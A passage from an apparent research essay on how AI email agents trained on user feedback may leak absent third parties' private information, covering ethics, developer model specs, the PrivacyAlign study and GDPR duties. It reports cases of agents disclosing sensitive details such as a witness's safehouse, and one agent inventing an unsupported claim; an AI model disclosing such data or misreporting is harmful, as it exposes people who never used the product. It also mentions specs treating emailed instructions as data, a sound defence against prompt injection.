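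Uniformity is a problem because Daniel can no longer choose whom to trust. Secretaries are indiscreet in different ways, and people learn whom not to tell. If every office he deals with runs the same model and ratings have pushed that model toward openness, he has no discreet office to turn to. This problem arises with training and with instructions that an operator gives to all its agents. It arises much less with notes that Maria's assistant keeps for itself, since agents that adapt only through private notes would vary much as secretaries do. However, a uniform agent might be more discreet than the average employee.

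We can test these answers by keeping the scale but removing the software, as with a staffing firm that supplies 100,000 secretaries and trains them all on client satisfaction forms. If its secretaries became known for repeating colleagues' medical news, few people would accept the excuse that clients liked it. Most would expect the firm to teach confidentiality, even though all its secretaries are human and have a conscience. So the firm, which shapes the habits of thousands, owes more than the secretary's employer, who owes little because he shapes only one person's habits. By the same reasoning, a hobbyist who runs an open model at home and corrects it herself is in much the same position as that employer.

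The argument therefore holds for companies that adapt agents on a large scale. But it shows only that they owe Daniel some safeguard. How strong the safeguard should be and what may override it depend on why his interests count, and moral theories disagree about that.

### Loyalty to the principal

Riedl and Desai take their answer from agency law, which governs people who act for others. Under that law, a human agent is a fiduciary with a duty of loyalty, so everything the agent does in that role must benefit the principal, the person the agent acts for. Riedl and Desai conclude that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to the principal except where this would break the law.

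In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $500. The agent finds two identical ones and picks the more expensive, because that seller has promised to help end animal cruelty and the agent's training favors such causes. The user pays extra for the developer's values without being asked. An assistant that writes less convincing emails for Maria because its developer worries about Daniel could be disloyal in the same way.

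This view has much in its favor. People will give an assistant their whole mailbox only if they trust it to be on their side. A lawyer who gave the opposing party's interests equal weight in every letter would be useless, and clients would stop telling lawyers the truth. Letting legislators set the limits in public is also more democratic than letting a company set them by its own ethics. A loyal agent would often protect Daniel anyway, since Maria needs her colleagues' trust.

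Lange's theory helps to explain why the duty of loyalty does not reach Daniel directly. Lange argues that developers are fiduciaries for people who use an assistant over a long period. The developer has discretion over interests central to the user's welfare, the user cannot adequately protect herself, and she comes to rely on the developer's judgment. The relationship is fiduciary because the developer undertakes to act for her by designing the assistant to present itself as doing so, and she reasonably relies on that. Daniel is at least as vulnerable as Maria, because he can't change a setting or cancel a subscription. But nobody has undertaken to act for him, and he can't rely on a product he has never heard of. Lange takes no position on what developers owe to people who aren't users.

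Daniel may still be owed something. Drivers have to watch out for pedestrians even though they owe them no fiduciary duty. Agency law protects some outsiders too. A seller who deals with an agent can sue the agent for losses if it exceeded its authority, and can treat the agent as the buyer if it hid that it was acting for someone else. Without such rules, Riedl and Desai argue, principals could keep the benefits of using agents and leave others with the harm, until nobody would deal with agents. The threat of refusing to deal works for sellers but not for Daniel, who never dealt with the agent and so has nothing to withhold.

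The legal limit on loyalty also leaves gaps. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) think it plausible to start from the rule that an agent may not do anything that would be illegal for its user, but they note that the law is sometimes ambiguous or doesn't address a situation. They want agents to respect societal norms as well as the intentions of users and developers. In one of their examples, a lawyer asks an assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback, and the assistant doesn't recognize that only the in-house team should see it. Loyalty gives the agent a reason to avoid that leak because it also hurts the lawyer, but loyalty may give no such reason in Daniel's case.

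### Rights, totals and reasonable rejection

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick described rights as side constraints, which limit how anyone may pursue even good goals. On this view, Maria's assistant may not use Daniel's illness to calm a client just because the client's relief is greater than Daniel's embarrassment. Because different people feel them, the relief does not make up for the embarrassment. Such a limit also does not loosen as complaints accumulate, which protects people who have no way to complain.

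It is harder to say which right the assistant would violate. In "The Right to Privacy" (1975), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that there is no single right to privacy, only a cluster of other rights, such as rights over one's body and property. Maria learned of the illness properly, and the assistant did not break into anything. The best candidate is a right to have others keep a confidence, but a colleague told Maria, and no one asked her to keep it quiet. Risk is also a difficulty, because almost any email could reveal something about someone, and a ban on every risk of a violation would stop the assistant from writing at all. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which still requires weighing interests.

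Impartial theories start by weighing the interests of everyone affected. Utilitarians, for instance, count a harm as equally bad whoever suffers it. The pain of babies and animals doesn't matter less because they cannot complain, so Daniel's silence is no reason to discount his interests. This approach also covers mistakes that a ban on disclosure would miss, such as leaving a drug allergy out of a referral letter.

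The usual objection is that enough small benefits to other people could outweigh a serious harm to Daniel. Defenders can reply that a full count includes later effects, such as colleagues who stop telling Maria when someone is ill. They can also say that impartial weighing is a standard for the people who design agents, and that agents should not do the calculation in each case. Developers have reason to agree. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In it, OpenAI warns that a model undermines people's agency if it acts on its own private view of their true wishes or of the best future for society.

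T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), seems well suited to people who are absent. Roughly, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject the principles that would allow it. The test compares objections one person at a time, so a thousand slightly annoyed clients do not add up to one large objection. The objections belong to positions that anyone might occupy, such as that of a person whose illness explains a delay. Daniel's objection therefore counts even if he never voices it or learns that there was anything to object to.

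Daniel could reasonably reject a principle that lets agents share a colleague's medical news whenever doing so makes an explanation more satisfying. He would lose control over who knows about his health, while without the principle Maria might only have to send one extra email. Maria could reasonably reject a principle that agents may never mention a colleague without consent, since she couldn't run a project that way. Daniel might reject it too if silence made him look careless. Both would find it much harder to reject a principle that agents should give outsiders the least revealing explanation that meets their need.

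The test is less clear about risk. Before anyone falls ill, every employee might accept a permissive rule, because it saves a little time each day and is very unlikely to embarrass them. After a leak, Daniel has a serious objection to the same rule. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge the rule by the objections people have before the leak or after it. The disagreement may not matter much in Daniel's case, because a vaguer email is so little burden that even a small risk of serious embarrassment could be reason enough to reject the permissive rule.

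### Aligning one agent with several parties

Multi-stakeholder alignment means aligning one system with several parties at once. Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, describe alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI agent, the user, the developer and society. An assistant can be misaligned by unduly favoring one of them over another, for example by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. Gabriel and colleagues think an intuitive sense of proportion will often be enough to detect this. They also tell developers not to focus only on what users prefer or intend, and warn that the preferences of the people who rate a model's answers may differ from what is good for society.

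Daniel has no obvious place in this scheme except as a member of society, where his interests could easily be overlooked. Society as a whole has hardly any stake in whether one client hears about one illness, and it might even gain slightly if business email became franker. Daniel has a large stake, so anyone who uses the scheme for privacy needs to count him separately.

Even then, there are several ways to combine his interests with everyone else's. The invented numbers below show how much better or worse off each person would be than if the assistant sent only a new delivery date.

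| Reply to the client | Maria | Client | Daniel | Total | Total if Daniel counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New date only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A member of the team is unexpectedly away" | +3 | +2 | −1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| "Daniel is ill" | +5 | +4 | −6 | 3 | 6 |

A weighted sum multiplies each person's score by a weight, adds the results and picks the reply with the highest total. If everyone has a weight of 1, the assistant writes that a member of the team is away. If Daniel's weight is *w*, that reply scores 5 − *w* and naming him scores 9 − 6*w*, so the assistant names him whenever *w* is below 0.8. Feedback can set this weight without anyone choosing it. At the reporting rates in the earlier model, 30% for omissions and 2% for leaks, a leak has one fifteenth of the influence of an omission. If *w* is 1/15, naming Daniel scores 8.6 and the other reply scores 4.9.

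Even when Daniel's interests get full weight, the gains to additional readers can outweigh them. If two people at the client's firm read the email and the second gains as much as the first, naming him scores 7 and the vaguer reply scores 6. More readers would probably also make things worse for Daniel, but naming him still scores higher unless his loss grows along with their satisfaction.

A constraint removes every reply that harms an absent person by more than some limit, say 2, then picks the best remaining reply for the people the agent serves. It rules out the reply that names Daniel and chooses the middle one, however many clients would enjoy the details. A veto lets anyone block a reply that would leave them worse off than a reply giving only the new date. Daniel would block both of the others, even the one that barely harms him, leaving only the new date. With Daniel at half weight,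 the three methods pick three different replies.

The constraint does best here, but it can fail too. Suppose Daniel has a dangerous infectious disease and visited the client's office two days ago, so the warning is worth 20 to the client. The sum now favors telling the client, by 19 to 4, and most people would agree. The constraint and the veto both forbid it, unless they include an exception for danger to others.

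It also matters what the agent knows about Daniel. He might prefer the client to know that he was ill, so naming him could be worth +2 to him, and all three methods would allow it. Suppose half of the people in his position feel that way and the other half would lose 6. The average loss is 2, so a constraint on average losses lets the assistant name everyone, which seriously harms half of them. A constraint on possible losses forbids naming anyone, which disappoints those who wanted the client to know. When an agent can't ask, I think withholding the name is the smaller mistake, because someone can still tell the client later, while a disclosure can't be undone.

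### What developers' published rules promise

Some developers publish rules for how their models should treat people who are not principals. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by authority: root rules, which no one can override in a conversation, then OpenAI's system-level rules, instructions from developers (operators, in the terms used here), instructions from users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. Its goals include preventing serious harm to "users or others", which includes Daniel. But its high-level commitment on privacy is to protect individuals "in their interactions with AI", and Daniel does not interact with the AI.

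The ranking also means that text a model reads through a tool, including an email, has no authority by default. This is a sensible defense against attackers who hide commands in messages, but it also means that if Daniel wrote "please don't tell the client I'm ill", his request would not bind the agent. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the October 2025 edition clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Daniel's request would then carry authority only if Maria would want the agent to honor it, which is very close to what the second step of the moral argument describes.

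OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. One of the new edition's five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms, as summarized in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This value comes much closer to describing what Daniel needs.

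Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found some protections strengthened and others weakened. The explanation of the purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing models from "exposing private personal information", and new guidance on using context tells the model not to reveal private information. If telling a client about a colleague's illness counts as such exposure, Maria could not authorize it. However, OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. That principle had asked agents to minimize irreversible actions, and a sent email is hard to take back. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. The general commitment on privacy has not changed.

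The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models addresses non-principals more directly, asking Claude to keep caring about the wellbeing of people it does not act for. For example, in a negotiation Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other side without representing its interests. The constitution also compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who handles entrusted information responsibly and does not harm third parties on a principal's behalf. It lists privacy among the values Claude should weigh when a request could cause harm. Like OpenAI, Anthropic wants its models to treat instructions found in emails as information rather than commands.

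In Daniel's case, Anthropic's text relies mostly on weighing considerations, with loyalty limited by a professional's scruples, while a root rule on private information would work as a constraint. Mowshowitz similarly contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Judgment can handle cases that no rule foresaw, such as a colleague who would rather people think they were ill than careless. But an outsider can more easily tell when a model has broken a rule than when its judgment has shifted.

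Both documents describe intended behavior, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", a caveat highlighted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The ranking of instructions also applies only to what people tell a model to do. A root rule outranks anything Maria types, but her thumbs-down is not an instruction. If a company trains on that feedback, how the next version of the model applies the rule can differ.

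## Who can speak for people who are absent

If users' complaints push an agent toward sharing, a developer could try to balance them by also collecting judgments from Daniel's side. Daniel doesn't know about the email, so he can't supply these himself and someone else has to stand in for him. The stand-in could be Maria, people the developer pays to rate messages, a panel of citizens, an advocacy group, or a language model that predicts his reaction.

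### Three tests for a representative

Parliaments face a similar difficulty, since they decide for millions of absent people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* starts from the work of Hanna Pitkin, who argued in 1967 that a representative must serve people's interests and also respond to what they want. Someone who keeps Daniel's illness secret may be protecting his interests, but isn't responding to his wishes if he would rather have the client know. Pitkin requires only that the wishes be "potentially there and potentially relevant", not that a representative carry out every one.

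A representative of an absent third party is anyone who acts in that person's interest, and in response to what the person wants or would want, when others decide how to handle the person's information. How good a representative is depends on whether the absent person authorized them, whether the absent person can hold them to account, and whether they judge as the absent person would.

Nobody passes the strict authorization test, because Daniel can't appoint someone to deal with an email he has never heard of. The philosopher Wendy Salkin offers a looser version for informal representatives, people whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although nobody elected them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Salkin thinks an audience may treat someone this way only if the person knows enough to speak for the group, is willing to, and has or *would have* the group's authorization.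 Any presumption against doing so must also be answered. Daniel might well have authorized some stand-ins and not others.

In a looser sense, accountability is the right to an explanation, which the political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes from the power to punish a representative. Where punishment works badly, she suggests choosing representatives who already want what the people they represent want, and expecting them to explain their decisions. Daniel can't punish anyone for a leak he doesn't know about, but a stand-in could still publish the reasons for their decisions where people like him can read them.

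One argument for giving absent people a say is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian that what touches all must have the approval of all. The political scientist Robert Dahl applied it to governments, and others have extended it to companies and individuals. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, puts the intuition behind it in personal terms: I should want a say in decisions that significantly affect my life.

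Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, uses the principle to argue that some foreigners should vote in other countries' elections. He argues that it once made sense for neighbors to govern themselves together because they affected each other most often and most deeply. Living nearby was a proxy for those effects, but it has become a poor one. Being a user seems to be a similar proxy. Developers listen to users partly because users are affected by what an agent does, but Daniel may be affected more.

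But Goodin's principle only settles who should vote on matters that people ought to decide by voting, and Maria's emails aren't such a matter. Fung and Gray describe more modest uses. The principle can serve as a "democratic tripwire", which gives others a reason to investigate when a decision damages someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it. Influence can also be passive, as when a rule obliges decision makers to review how their choices affect other people. Daniel's case clearly sets off the tripwire. A review on his behalf is probably the most that an agent could manage for every email, and its value depends on who does it.

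### The user as proxy

Most products leave it to the user by default to speak for people who are absent. Liu and colleagues read the privacy policies of 20 makers of video doorbells and smart cameras and found that the vendors who acknowledged bystanders did so only in disclaimers that made the device's owner responsible for any recording of them. In an earlier count they cite, only 2 of 17 manufacturers mentioned bystanders.

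Daniel didn't choose Maria for this role, but he can hold her to account better than he could a stranger, because he can walk over to her desk if he ever learns about the email. Her judgment is harder to assess, because studies by Guo and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues suggest that users may share data subjects' standards but still overlook leaks in an agent's draft.

Smart homes raise a similar question, because the person who controls a device may not be the only one it records. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (2018) asked people how acceptable they found various information flows. Owners of smart devices were generally a little more accepting than non-owners, but the two groups' average verdicts agreed on which flows were acceptable. The gap was widest for information used to maintain the device or develop new features, which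 benefits owners. This is mildly reassuring about letting users speak for absent people, although people who own no device are not the same as people recorded by someone else's device.

Alshehri, Spielman and colleagues noted in *Exploring the Privacy Concerns of Bystanders in Smart Homes* (2022) that research on bystanders has mainly examined their concerns from their own perspective, and set out to cover owners' views as well. Asking both sides can show where owners misread silence. In interviews with American nannies and with parents who employed nannies, the nannies often hesitated to ask about cameras, while the parents assumed the nannies didn't care.

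A user learns what other people mind mainly from those close to her, who may not be representative. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) summarizes research in which friends and relatives of a device's owner tended to worry less than people who hardly knew the owner. Bystanders' preferences also vary, as Frik, Zhan and colleagues note in *Who Cares?* (2025), so an owner who has asked one visitor can't assume the next one agrees.

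Users who care about absent people may still fail to protect their privacy. *If You Can't Beat them, Join them* (2017) describes economic models of social apps in which even rational users who considered their friends' well-being might install apps with invasive privacy practices. Similarly, Maria can care about Daniel and still need to calm a client.

### Paid strangers and PrivacyAlign

A stranger who gains nothing from the email might judge it more fairly. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri et al., 2026) is the largest test so far of training agents on such strangers' views of privacy. Three language models wrote 1,350 scenarios in which an agent has read someone's mail, files or customer records and must send a message. For each scenario, the researchers kept two drafts of the message, at least one of which all three models had flagged as leaking private information. They paid 599 people on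 the survey platform Prolific to compare the drafts, and collected 3,516 annotations.

Each annotator read a short story, the user's instruction and two drafts, then marked whether each draft leaked or omitted something, chose a favorite and explained why. In one scenario, an aid worker asks for an email telling a UN refugee agency officer in Kenya which households need extra rations. One draft gives names, family sizes and registration numbers. The other adds children's malnutrition measurements and a nursing mother's symptoms. All three annotators preferred the shorter draft.

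Two annotators agreed about whether a draft leaked 78.4% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Annotators called a little over half of the drafts leaky, so two people who labeled drafts at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.784 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.56.

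A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so 0.56 is moderate. For omissions, annotators agreed 75.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.12 because they marked so few omissions that labels assigned at random at the same rate would also mostly match.

Agreement about ordinary emails would probably be lower. Tamber and colleagues kept only pairs in which most of the model judges also agreed on the better draft, which removed many close calls. Some stories also gave hints. One told annotators that certain information "must not reach school administration", though the page also reminded them to use their own judgment. People agreed much less often in Guo and colleagues' study, which varied the same message by degrees.

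#### From annotations to a reward

To train an agent on these judgments, Tamber and colleagues had it write four new drafts for each training scenario. A frozen copy of the original model compared every pair of drafts, with the annotators' labels and explanations for the two older drafts in its prompt. It scored each pair from −2 to +2, in both orders to cancel any bias toward the draft shown first. A draft's reward was its average margin over the other three, so a draft that won by 2, won by 1 and tied would earn 1. Training made the higher-scoring drafts more likely. Very short drafts lost up to four points, because otherwise the agent could have avoided leaks by writing almost nothing.

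The table shows what this did to three small open models on 200 scenarios that they had not trained on.

| Model | Leaks before (%) | Leaks after (%) | Omissions before (%) | Omissions after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 56.1 | 28.6 | 53.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.0 | 40.8 | 49.4 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 41.2 | 41.2 | 48.8 |

Leaks fell sharply in all three models, while omissions changed little in two and rose noticeably in Qwen3-8B. The judges that produced these scores had also read the annotators' notes, so the results mainly show that the agents learned to satisfy people like the annotators. On PrivacyLens, which has different scenarios, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, but the two Qwen models improved by only about two points.

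One of the trained agents handled a case much like Daniel's. A manager asked for a message telling the personnel director why an employee, Mateo Ruiz, was absent, and wanted it to give only the high-level reason. The files showed that Ruiz had testified in a legal case, received death threats and was in a safehouse. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the safehouse and the police protection. The trained Nemotron model wrote that he was out for a personal reason, but added, apparently without basis, that his absence was "non-disruptive".

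The researchers also tried a separate reward model, which learned to predict the annotators' preferences and leak labels but not their omission labels. With this reward, omissions rose to about 60% in all three agents. Tamber and colleagues think the reward model responded far more to leaks than to omissions. Maria's office has the opposite imbalance, since most of the feedback there results from omissions.

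#### Whose norms the annotators supply

Tamber and colleagues write that an agent's decisions must match what users "actually want", and also that a disclosure should respect the expectations of "the people it affects". These goals conflict whenever Maria wants to send something that Daniel would mind. The annotation page favors Daniel. On it, the researchers ask what would feel invasive or risky "for the subject", tell annotators to put privacy first, and warn them if they prefer the only draft they marked as leaking. This protects data subjects, but it also means the researchers, more than the annotators, decided how to weigh a leak against an omission.

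The annotators have no personal connection to any of the cases. The researchers required them to have a university degree, speak fluent English and be at least 21, and each judged only six scenarios. They can probably tell that a logistics officer doesn't need a nursing mother's symptoms, but they may not know whether the mother would object. She might want the officer to have the details if she thought they would get food to her children sooner. Nobody can ask her, because a language model invented her. The dataset can therefore show whether annotators agree with each other and with the researchers, but not whether they judge as data subjects would.

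Strangers do somewhat better than expected on authorization and accountability. Daniel never appointed them, but he might prefer them to Maria because they have no client to please. They also had to write down their reasons, and the researchers released the dataset openly. This makes them modestly accountable, though Daniel can't replace an annotator whose reasons he dislikes.

The scenarios record whether the information concerns the sender, a third party or several people, and Tamber and colleagues balanced these groups. But they don't report agreement, leaks or the effects of training separately for each group, so Nemotron's improvement could have come mostly from protecting the sender's own information. Since the data are public, someone could check this fairly easily.

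### Panels and advocacy groups

A citizen panel would spend longer on fewer questions. It could follow the Citizens' Assembly in British Columbia, where ordinary citizens assessed the province's voting system and designed an alternative. A panel on AI assistants might discuss whether an assistant should ever give clients a medical reason for a delay. Most members would be both users and data subjects, since nearly everyone appears in somebody else's mailbox. Daniel would not have chosen them, but they could hear from people who have been ill at work and explain their conclusions publicly.

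In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury on an Australian environmental issue and found that the jurors' attitudes changed more while they were receiving information than during the formal discussion. If the same is true of a jury on privacy, an operator that writes the briefing could influence the verdict without taking part in the discussion.

Advocacy groups, such as unions and patients' associations, know more about particular harms, and data-protection law gives some non-profit bodies a formal role. Their members authorize them to some extent, and they have to answer to funders and protect their reputations. But Daniel may not be a member, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such groups can neglect the worst-off people they speak for. A patients' association might also want more openness about illness at work to reduce stigma,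 while Daniel wants fewer people to know.

People often trust a spokesperson who shares their condition, but Salkin points out that speaking publicly as a member of a group can expose someone to serious harm. For example, a person with a concealed illness would have to reveal it to argue for keeping it secret. This is a good reason to let outsiders speak for such people, provided the outsiders consult them privately.

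Panels and advocacy groups can only help write general rules. They can't read Maria's email before it goes out, and showing it to them would itself be a leak.

### A model that imagines the data subject

A language model can review every email. Asking it to imagine Daniel draws on democratic theory. Millions of people can't all talk to each other, so Goodin's chapter *Democratic Deliberation Within* proposes making absent people "imaginatively present" in the minds of those who decide. In *Reflective Democracy*, Goodin suggests that citizens put themselves in the place of people they know only from reading or hearsay, and consider how each would respond to a proposal.

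Models can already predict fairly well what strangers would object to. Tamber and colleagues labeled leaks in 60 drafts and compared their labels with those of paid annotators and models. The annotators' majority label agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.62. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached 0.59 without human annotations to guide it, though four leading models averaged 0.45. Giving the models the annotators' notes raised their average agreement with each other on leaks from 0.47 to 0.71.

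Speaking for one person is harder. To reconstruct the unpublished labels for the CIMemories benchmark, Tamber and colleagues had GPT-5.5 play various personas and label which facts about someone had to stay private. Under its labels, an employee needed to tell a performance review committee that they had missed no work since becoming sober, and a job candidate needed to volunteer a past violation of medication records. A real person would probably hesitate over both. GPT-5.5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so a more careful attempt might do better.

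An agent needs information to imagine what an absent person would want. Flemings and colleagues tested prompts that gave a model either the general population's privacy norms or an individual's own past decisions. For Daniel, only the general norms are available, and they describe an average employee. The agent could collect his past decisions, but the operator would then be keeping a file on the sensitivities of a man who never used its product.

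The simulated Daniel could also change as the agent does. After Goel and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, it approved almost every disclosure it was asked about. If the same model also played Daniel, he would approve them too. Tamber and colleagues kept their judge frozen while they trained the agent. A simulated data subject would need at least that much separation from the agent, and the real Daniel still couldn't correct the simulation.

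### Asking the person herself

Daniel knows his own wishes better than any proxy does. Zhou et al. (2024) built ThingPoll, a smart-home system that tells guests what the devices in a house collect, lets them state their preferences, and guides a negotiation with the homeowner. To speed up the process, ThingPoll first estimates each person's preferences from a privacy profile, and guests can correct the estimate.

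Asking someone who is absent, unlike asking a guest in the house, means sending a message that may itself reveal information about other people. Suppose Maria's assistant writes to Daniel, "The client is unhappy about the delay. May I say that you're ill?" Daniel would then learn that a colleague told Maria about his illness and that her software reads such emails. He might be glad to know, and he arguably has a right to. But the colleague may have spoken in confidence, and Maria may not want her team to hear that the client is angry.

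Contacting someone may also require data that the agent shouldn't have. To ask Mateo Ruiz for permission, an agent would have to find a way to reach a man in hiding, and the attempt could put him in danger. In a less dramatic case, the agent would have to work out which "Sam" a friend's email mentions and search for an address. If it picked the wrong Sam, asking the question would leak private information.

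Even when the agent can reach the right person, that person may not be able to answer freely. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026) notes that social and economic pressures make it hard for domestic workers and other bystanders to assert their preferences about smart devices. An employee who is ill may feel similar pressure when his project manager's assistant sends him a request. It is also unclear who should ask for consent. Chiang et al. (2024) found no substantial understanding of who should be responsible for gathering consent to data collection in smart homes.

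The number of requests is also a problem. In an office of 50 people whose assistants each send ten messages a day that mention a colleague, everyone would receive about ten requests a day, and most people would soon approve them without reading them.

Often the agent doesn't need to ask, because it can do the task without the information. If a new date satisfies the client, Daniel has nothing to decide. Asking makes sense when the disclosure would help with the task or help Daniel, when he already knows that Maria has the information, and when she has an ordinary way to reach him. He also needs time to answer and an easy way to refuse. Maria should then probably ask him herself, since she can judge how to put it.

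Asking is easier before anything has happened. The firm could ask all its employees what clients may hear about their absences, and let them change their answers privately at any time. The question wouldn't reveal that anyone was ill or that any client had complained, and Daniel could say that he would rather people knew. But this only works for people the firm already deals with. The firm can't ask a friend's former husband who appears in Maria's mailbox, and her assistant shouldn't go looking for him.

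## What data-protection law gives people outside the feedback loop

Suppose Maria's firm is in the European Union, where the GDPR applies, or in the United Kingdom, which kept its own version after leaving. Daniel has legal rights over the email about his illness, even if he has no contract, account or contact with the assistant's maker. The GDPR protects people because data are about them, and it puts most of its duties on whoever decides why and how to use the data. Those duties apply even if nobody complains, so the GDPR could help offset one-sided feedback.

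The message telling the client that Daniel is ill would probably be unlawful there. Article 9 forbids processing data about health, religion, sex life and a few other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies, such as the data subject's explicit consent, and client satisfaction is not an exception. It is less clear whether the law gives Daniel any say and, if so, whether he gets it before the agent learns to send such messages or only afterwards.

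### Who has to answer to Daniel

The GDPR does not apply to a "purely personal or household activity", but the EU's Court of Justice has read this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church worker wrote on a web page about her parish colleagues that one of them had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. The Court held that the exemption does not cover publication to an unlimited number of people on the internet, and that the foot injury counted as health data. In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech homeowner put up a camera after attacks on his house. The Court refused him the exemption because the camera also filmed the street and the entrance to the house opposite, but accepted that his interest in protecting his family and property could count in his favor. Both cases arose under the GDPR's predecessor, which contained the same exemption.

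The exemption does not cover Maria's email to a client, because that is work. It matters more for her brother, whose clinic appointment is in the family calendar. If Maria's assistant at home mentions it to their mother, Maria is probably exempt, in which case the GDPR gives him no way to challenge her at any stage. But one of the GDPR's recitals, which are explanatory notes that help courts interpret it, confirms that the law still binds companies that provide the means for household activities. The company behind the assistant therefore can't rely on Maria's exemption.

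That company's obligations depend on its role. A controller decides the purposes and means of processing, while a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. Maria's firm is the controller for its emails to clients. The company that supplies the assistant is a processor as long as it follows the firm's instructions, but it becomes a controller if it uses the emails for its own purposes, such as improving its model. Daniel can exercise most of his rights only against a controller, so he may have to go to the firm about the message and to the supplier about the training.

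An AI agent is never itself responsible for the data it handles. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) accepts in *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agents, that deployers do not fully control what agents do. But deployers still choose whether to use an agent and how much risk to tolerate, so they remain responsible.

### Duties that apply before the agent adapts

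Purpose limitation, in Article 5, requires a controller to collect data for specified purposes and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, the controller considers how the old and new purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect people, and what safeguards exist. This test is close to the comparison used in contextual integrity. Planning the work, placating a client, and training a model on the resulting conversation are three different purposes.

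The rule is weaker when the stated purpose is broad. The ICO warns that organizations could define an agent's purposes broadly enough to cover anything it might do. A purpose such as "helping staff communicate" would cover nearly every email in Maria's office.

For information outside the sensitive categories, such as Daniel's divorce or his search for another job, a firm would usually rely on legitimate interests under Article 6. The firm has to identify a legitimate interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the data subject's interests do not override it. Good relations with a client are a legitimate interest. Mentioning the divorce would normally fail the necessity step, because giving the client a new delivery date would serve them about as well. If it passed, the firm would still have to consider whether Daniel could reasonably expect it to mention his divorce.

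Unlike user feedback, the balancing test gives weight to people who say nothing. But the firm that conducts the test also benefits from the result. Whoever does the weighing will also receive clients' complaints as new evidence of the firm's interest, but will hear nothing from Daniel. Purpose limitation and the balancing test both apply before an agent adapts, but under both, someone else considers Daniel's interests and he has no say.

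Article 25 requires data protection by design, meaning controllers must build safeguards into a system when they plan it and while they run it. The most important recent case on this duty, *Russmedia*, concerned a woman who was not a customer of the company she sued. In August 2018, someone anonymously posted an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, with her photographs and telephone number, in which she appeared to offer sexual services. Russmedia, which owned the site, removed the advertisement within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court sided with the company, reasoning that it merely hosted what its users wrote.

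The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in December 2025. It held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement, because the public could see the advertisement only through the marketplace. Such a company must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception applies. *CJEU Case C-492/23*, a summary by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), shows that the Court based these duties on the general articles about accountability, responsibility and protection by design, rather than on any special rule for marketplaces.

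The reasoning in *Russmedia* could extend to AI agents. If a company that publishes what a user submits must first check it for other people's sensitive data, a company whose agent picks such data out of a mailbox and puts it in a draft should arguably do at least as much. The woman in the case was also better placed than Daniel, because she found the advertisement.

This argument has limits. The Court stressed that the risk was very high where a site let people post anonymously about someone else, whereas Maria is identifiable and her email goes to one client. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the ruling as covering marketplaces that process data in users' content for their own commercial purposes. A supplier acting purely as a processor does not do this, so the duty to check would then fall on Maria's firm. Bird & Bird's *CJEU's Russmedia decision* also questions whether small firms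 and busy platforms can practically carry out such checks. At the least, the ruling shows that an EU court will sometimes require protection for an outsider without waiting for the outsider to object.

Only one provision could give Daniel a say before any processing starts. If a planned use of data is likely to create a high risk for people, the controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment. Under Article 35(9), it must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives "where appropriate", subject to the protection of commercial interests. Maria's firm could consult its employees through its works council, but would find it much harder to consult the outsiders who appear in its mailboxes.

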